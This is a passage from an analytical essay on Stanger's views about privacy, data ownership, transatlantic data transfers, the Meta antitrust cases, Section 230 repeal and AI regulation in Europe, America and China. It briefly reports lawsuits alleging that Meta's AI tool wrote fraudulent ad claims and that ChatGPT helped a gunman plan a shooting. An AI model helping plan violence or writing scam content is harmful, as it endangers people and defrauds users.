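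Critics think the member states have given away too much. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, concludes that the member states would make data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of privacy. People's right to see their own data is also in dispute. The Commission wants to let companies refuse requests that abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. But Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in Turki's report for netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage (2026), the package would weaken employees' data rights. Turki adds that the Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment.

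The drivers' case bears on the knowledge inequality that worries Stanger. An access request is one of the few ways an ordinary person can find out what a company knows, so limiting such requests would widen the gap.

### Can people own their data?

Ownership might give people more power, because companies that want data would have to buy it at a price the owner accepts. But data about one person often reveals something about others.

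Suppose a company wants to know whether two siblings, Anna and Ben, each carry a gene for a disease. Anna would give up her privacy for €10, but Ben would want €100. Knowing for certain about either of them is worth €40 to the company. If the siblings' genes were unrelated, Anna would sell, Ben would refuse, and both would be content.

But Anna's test lets the company make a good guess about Ben. Suppose Ben values his privacy at €100, and the guess costs him €80 of that and is worth €15 to the company. Anna sells for €12, since the price only has to cover her own loss. Ben now has only €20 of privacy left to protect, and certainty about him is worth another €25 to the company. If it offers him €22, he has reason to accept.

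Both sales are voluntary, yet the siblings receive €34 for privacy they valued at €110. The company gains information worth €80, so the losses exceed the gains by €30. Ben's low price also makes it look as if he hardly cares about his privacy.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model the general case in *Too Much Data*. In their model, a platform buys data from users whose information is correlated. Each sale makes it less valuable for others to keep their data private, so prices fall and people share too much. In some cases, total welfare would be higher with no data market. One remedy they suggest is for a trusted intermediary to remove whatever the data reveal about people who did not sell.

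The result depends on the company using the information in ways that people dislike. If it used Anna's test to develop a treatment, Ben might be glad that she had sold it. Still, the model is a strong argument against relying on individual ownership, and it fits Stanger's distinction between consumers and citizens well. Yet the remedy she recommends is bargaining between individuals and companies. The GDPR is better in principle, because a company that infers something about Ben needs a legal ground for using his data, whatever Anna has agreed to. In practice, though, Ben may never find out that the company has inferred anything about him.

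### Foreigners and the Fourth Amendment

Stanger writes that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners from American surveillance, which is true of foreigners abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. Congress later allowed the intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. A European who uses an American email service therefore has less protection from the US government than an American does.

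In 2021 Stanger called extending the amendment to Europeans "a promising change" but asked why they should get a privilege that other foreigners lack. The existing rule at least treats all foreigners alike. In Naudet's interview *Big Tech's Rise to Political Power* (2022), she proposed extending the amendment to citizens of NATO allies to strengthen cooperation against autocracy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

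NATO membership is a poor guide to who should have privacy. The proposal would cover Turks but not Austrians or the Irish, whose countries are in the EU but not in NATO. It would therefore leave out Vienna, where digital humanism began. It also would not protect anyone from the companies themselves.

Europe has pressed for something similar through its rules on data transfers. The GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The Court of Justice struck down two agreements on transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In response, President Biden issued an order in 2022 that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from people in approved countries. The European Commission accepted these safeguards in July 2023 and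 approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework. The order is weaker than a constitutional right because a president can withdraw it, but it protects Austrians, which Stanger's proposal would not do.

The agreement is still in force. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed to the Court of Justice. He argues that the review court is not independent enough and that the safeguards on bulk collection are too weak.

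A newer problem is the independence of the FTC, which enforces the promises that companies make when they join. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the campaign group noyb said in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling had major implications for the agreement. Max Schrems, the group's founder, won both earlier cases and is preparing a third.

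Officials on both sides are calmer. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes an American official who expects no practical effect on the FTC's work. A Commission official noted that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the agreement, and that companies can also transfer data under standard contracts. In November 2026, more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the agreement. But American and European officials also defended two earlier agreements, and lost both times.

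### The case against Facebook

The lawsuit against Facebook that Stanger told her readers to watch failed. Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam had joined it, according to Justia's *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but the states did not sue until December 2020. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2021, before Springer had published Stanger's chapter, and the appeals court agreed in April 2023 that the states had waited too long.

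The FTC had filed its own suit at the same time, and that one reached trial. In November 2025, after six weeks of evidence, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the FTC had to prove Meta holds a monopoly now, whatever its position when it bought the two companies. Boasberg found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. In his opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he wrote that it might once have made sense to treat social networking and social media as separate markets, but that the distinction had since broken down.

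The FTC has appealed, and in October it was urging the appeals court to reinstate the suit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* (2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked the court not to reinstate it.

Boasberg's ruling helps Stanger on one point, because if people do move between Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, voting with their feet is more realistic than it looked when Facebook seemed to own the main alternatives. But all three collect data to target the advertising they sell, so someone who leaves one for another gains little privacy. Stanger had come close to saying this by 2022, when she told Naudet that the main problem was the "ad-driven business model", not size or monopoly. On that view, the states could have won their case and still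 left most of the harm in place.

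## What does the argument imply for regulating AI?

Stanger gives AI little more than a page in the volume that Werthner and colleagues edited. Her argument, which rests on a theory about government, implies that democracies require limits on AI that China does not need.

### From private government to a values alignment problem

Stanger borrows the term "private government" from the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who uses it for a government with arbitrary, unaccountable power over its subjects. It is private in the sense that those subjects have no say in how it works. A dictatorship can therefore be a private government, while a democracy is public because it answers to its citizens.

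Stanger adds that a private government recognises no protected sphere free from its oversight. She writes "protected public sphere", but this is probably a slip, since her examples concern private life. She mentions China's one-child policy and its later efforts to get single women to marry and have children, both of which treat family size as the state's business. She also cites James Comey, the former FBI director, who said in 2020 that talks with China about technology transfer usually break down over the American distinction between private and public uses.

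Stanger argues that a right to privacy makes sense only if some parts of life are off limits to the state. China's leaders reject such limits, so they can use AI to watch people without violating their own principles, but a democratic government that did the same would violate its own. Stanger calls this conflict a "values alignment problem". AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people want. Stanger's problem would remain even if they succeeded, because a government might want an obedient system for tracking its critics.

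When Stanger writes that the West "cannot" do what China is doing, she means that it cannot do so and keep its values. Democracies can still try. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a risk score to choose childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's score. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Public government did not prevent the abuse, but it did make ministers answer for it, and the Dutch government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021, a few months before Stanger finished the chapter.

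### Companies as private governments

Anderson's book *Private Government* (2017) is chiefly about American employers. In one of her examples, Apple made shop workers queue without pay while managers searched their bags. The workers could quit, but they had no say in the rule. Stanger leaves employers out of the chapter and applies the idea of private government only to China, although it fits technology companies just as well.

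Stanger (2024) made that connection later, in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, where she likened Meta's Oversight Board to "the private government of the monarch's court". The board hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts and accounts. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension of Trump's account but objected to an indefinite penalty, and gave Facebook six months to publish clear rules. Stanger writes that Facebook never did. That is too harsh, since in June 2021 the company announced a two-year ban and a scale of penalties for public figures who inflame unrest. But the comparison is still good, because Facebook wrote those rules itself and its users had no vote on them.

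### Is China free of the problem?

In August 2021, a few months after Stanger finished the chapter, China adopted its Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people much the same rights against companies as the GDPR does. If a company makes an important decision about someone by automated means alone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse the decision. No American federal law gives people a general right of this kind.

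China does recognise a private sphere against companies. But Stanger is right on the point that matters most to her argument, because protection against the state is much weaker. The law covers state bodies, but they may use personal data to carry out their legal duties, and they need not tell people if that would hinder the work. The courts that would hear a complaint answer to the Communist Party.

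Stanger goes too far in saying that the values alignment problem does not exist in China. China lacks the conflict with individual rights, but its developers still have to align their models with the Party's values, because a model trained on vast amounts of text may produce sentences the Party forbids. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must respect personal information and prevent discrimination. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and block content that encourages people to overthrow the state.

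Stanger has since found something to admire in Chinese practice. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Stanger (2024) told a House committee that Americans could insist on the targets for well-being, test scores and screen time that she says users enjoy on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Her proposal differs from Chinese practice because Americans would settle this through public debate and legislation. But it still implies that a democracy can copy some of what China does with algorithms, provided that citizens choose it and can change their minds.

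### Machine learning and the individual

Stanger writes in the chapter that a world run by statistical machine learning is at odds with government based on individual rights, but she does not explain why. In the slides for a June lecture at TU Wien, *Digital Humanism and Democracy in Geopolitical Context*, Stanger (2021) worried that machine learning can be unreliable, opaque and vulnerable to attack. Engineers can reduce all three of these serious faults, but the conflict with individual rights would remain, as a simple example shows.

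Suppose 100 people who look alike in a bank's data apply for a loan. They live in the same district and have similar jobs and incomes. The bank's software predicts that people like them will miss payments, so the bank refuses all 100. The prediction is right for 70. The other 30 would have paid on time, but the bank refuses them because of what similar people did. Each of those 30 can reasonably ask the bank to look at their own record. A better model might cut the number of mistaken refusals from 30 to 10, but those 10 people would have the same complaint.

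Going back to relying on the bank's staff would not necessarily help, because loan officers generalise too and might misjudge 40 people instead of 30. The 30 can fairly ask for a reason, a chance to correct mistakes and a person with the power to change the decision. Stanger's call for "greater transparency in algorithmic judgments" is useful here, because an applicant who does not know that her district counted against her cannot explain that she moved there last month.

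European law now gives people some of this. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit firm had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

In her slides, Stanger also asked whether three principles for "beneficial machines" could guard against the tyranny of the majority. The principles come from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, though the slides do not name him. They are that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what these are, and that it learns about them from human behaviour. Russell argues that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them correct it or switch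 it off.

Stanger's question mark is justified. Suppose a town of 100 people is considering face-recognition cameras outside a mosque. Ninety residents would feel slightly safer, a gain of 1 point each, and the ten who worship there would lose 5 points each. A machine that only adds up preferences would install the cameras, because the total gain of 90 exceeds the total loss of 50. A right to worship unwatched is meant to protect the ten even when the sum goes against them. Russell discusses conflicts between people's preferences in his book, and a designer could add rights as limits on what the machine may do, but his three principles do not include them.

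Learning from behaviour raises a further difficulty if Stanger is right to separate consumers from citizens. Someone's habit of scrolling through videos until two in the morning reveals very little about the rules she would vote for.

### From reviewing Section 230 to repealing it

In 2021 Stanger wanted Americans to study Europe's experience before deciding what to do about Section 230, but by February 2024 she favored abolishing it. She argued for repeal in *Wired* with Jaron Lanier, then in her testimony that April and in the journal *Daedalus* that summer.

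Her main reason was generative AI. Stanger told the committee that reform might once have made sense, but that generative AI "will automate all these damages", meaning the harm social media does to democracy and mental health. In *Daedalus*, she discusses a 2022 proposal from a commission convened by Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone to keep the liability shield for platforms that joined a self-regulatory body under a new federal agency. She compares the proposal to the approach of the EU, which she had recommended as a model three years earlier. She calls the proposal reasonable for its time, but thinks AI will now produce more harmful material than any agency could oversee.

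Repealing Section 230 is an odd response to large amounts of false content, however, because the law matters only when somebody has a legal claim. If an AI-generated image falsely shows a named teacher committing a crime, the teacher may have a claim for defamation, and repeal could let her sue the platform. But a machine-written post saying that an election was rigged usually gives nobody a claim, because the First Amendment protects most political falsehoods, so repeal would leave the post up. And if the volume of material would overwhelm an agency, it would surely overwhelm courts, which take one case at a time.

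Stanger also argued that American leadership in AI depends on repealing Section 230, because platforms that compete for attention fill the internet with poor writing, and a model is only as good as the data it learns from. But American models have improved enormously since 2024, even though Section 230 is still law.

### The case against repeal

While writing the *Daedalus* essay, Stanger asked GPT-4 for the best arguments against repeal and found its answer flat. Techdirt had much better ones.

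Techdirt's *Has Wired Given Up On Fact Checking?* disputes Stanger and Lanier's view that Section 230 pushed the internet towards advertising. Congress wrote the provision in response to lawsuits against CompuServe and Prodigy, which charged subscriptions, and America Online was earning more from fees than from advertising when it won the *Zeran* case. So the provision does not require an advertising business. It may still have helped such businesses grow, since a platform that carries billions of posts saves a great deal by not being liable for them.

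The objections in Techdirt's *Congressional Testimony On Section 230 Was So Wrong* are more damaging. Stanger told Congress that without Section 230, companies would "need only uphold the First Amendment", but the First Amendment restrains the government, not companies. If companies had to carry all lawful speech, a knitting forum could not ban political arguments, and much of the harassment that worries Stanger would stay online.

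Techdirt also expects a "moderator's dilemma". If platforms were liable only for unlawful material they knew about, as distributors were before Section 230, they could protect themselves by not checking what users post, or by deleting too much, as the judges in *Zeran* feared. Stanger responds to the concern about excessive deletion by saying that users could sue for breach of contract over politically motivated removals. Such lawsuits would rarely succeed, because most platforms' terms give them wide freedom to remove posts.

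The hardest problem for Stanger is the cost of lawyers, which Meta can afford but a volunteer who runs a server on the decentralised network Mastodon cannot. She told the hearing that small businesses are better placed than giants to control what is on their sites, and she suggests in *Daedalus* that AI could help them do it. But even a site that has done nothing wrong needs a lawyer if someone sues it. Repeal could therefore leave Meta, whose power Stanger wants to reduce, with fewer rivals.

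Wikipedia has the same fear, but Stanger was "not convinced" that it was in danger, because humans with First Amendment rights edit it and its articles do not go viral. Techdirt is right that this misses the point. People with First Amendment rights are often sued for defamation, and someone angry about an article may sue even if few people have read it.

Stanger later supported a narrower plan that deals with Wikipedia much better. In *Sunset and Renew*, Lanier, Stanger and Tang propose to "repeal and renew" Section 230. Companies would lose their protection for algorithms that amplify posts but keep it for people's direct speech. Wikipedia would be safe because it does not sell virality. Stanger and her coauthors think the line is easy to draw because companies openly advertise their engagement algorithms as a product. It may be harder to draw for a search engine, which also has to rank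 what it finds. The plan also would not resolve Techdirt's objection that a recommendation is an opinion and therefore protected speech.

### Congress and the courts

The House bill that Stanger supported in 2024 would have ended Section 230 on December 31, 2025, but Congress never passed it. In December 2025, ten senators, five from each party, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). According to Senator Dick Durbin's office, it would repeal the provision two years after becoming law so that people harmed online could sue (*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). California Insider reported that a House bill from Harriet Hageman would end Section 230 sooner, at the end of 2026.

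Neither sunset bill has left committee, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Richard Blumenthal, one of the Senate bill's sponsors, was asked about its chances. He said he would like a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, which he thought had stronger support from both parties (Medill News Service).

Plaintiffs are already suing over what AI produces. Section 230 covers only other people's content, so it gives a company a weaker defence when the company's own software writes the text. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares two rulings that show the difference. The same California judge issued both on March 24, 2026, in cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook.

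In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false claims for the scammers, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge ruled that Section 230 protected the company. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, because a federal securities law barred their state-law claims once they alleged that Meta had helped make false statements about shares.

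Other courts see amplification differently. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds no settled rule for generative AI.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026) reports that, despite the uncertainty, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. In Florida, a widow suing the company says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the university shooting that killed her husband. She is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), which would remain available even if Section 230 were repealed.

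These cases weaken Stanger's argument that generative AI makes repealing Section 230 necessary, because the law may not protect a chatbot's output. They support her narrower proposal, since the *Suddeth* plaintiffs lost a case about the kind of amplification that she, Lanier and Tang want to expose to lawsuits.

### AI laws in Europe and America

Stanger's hope for transatlantic cooperation on AI looked more reasonable at first than it does now. On June 15, 2021, the day of her TU Wien lecture, the EU and the United States set up a joint council on trade and technology, which later agreed on a plan for measuring how trustworthy AI systems are. In September 2024 both signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. But the Trump administration refused to sign the closing declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the two sides have mostly written their AI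 laws separately.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what Stanger had in mind. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, by companies as well as governments. The ban puts into law her claim about what open societies cannot do. For "high-risk" uses, such as scoring people for loans or deciding who gets public benefits, the Act also requires companies to test their systems, keep records and make sure a human can oversee them.

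Those duties were due to start in August 2026 and would have helped the 30 loan applicants. But an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Europe has kept its ban on social scoring, the use of AI that most resembles China's, while delaying protection against more ordinary uses.

California and New York have focused on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which Stanger would probably support. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws help governments learn more of what AI companies know, but neither entitles a rejected loan applicant to the reason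 for the decision.

Stanger's own proposals are now broader than any of these laws. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), she joined the political theorist Danielle Allen and others in calling for "power-sharing liberalism", the idea that people are free only if they share power as equals. Besides limiting harm, they want governments to invest heavily in public goods, skilled public staff and democracy. Stanger worried in 2021 about the gap in knowledge between regulators and companies, which better staff would narrow.

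### Zuboff's view of AI

Zuboff starts from the business model instead. In *El País* in December 2025, she argued that AI extends surveillance capitalism. If she is right, rules written specifically for AI will achieve little as long as companies can keep taking and trading personal data.

The advertising tool in the *Bouck* case fits her view well, because Meta was using AI to improve the business she had described years earlier. Developers who train models on other people's writing and pictures without asking also treat human experience as free raw material. Her theory is less helpful for a program that a firm subscribes to for checking its accounts, since the seller has no need to predict or shape anyone's private behaviour. It does not explain the Dutch benefits scandal either, because the tax authority did not sell advertising.
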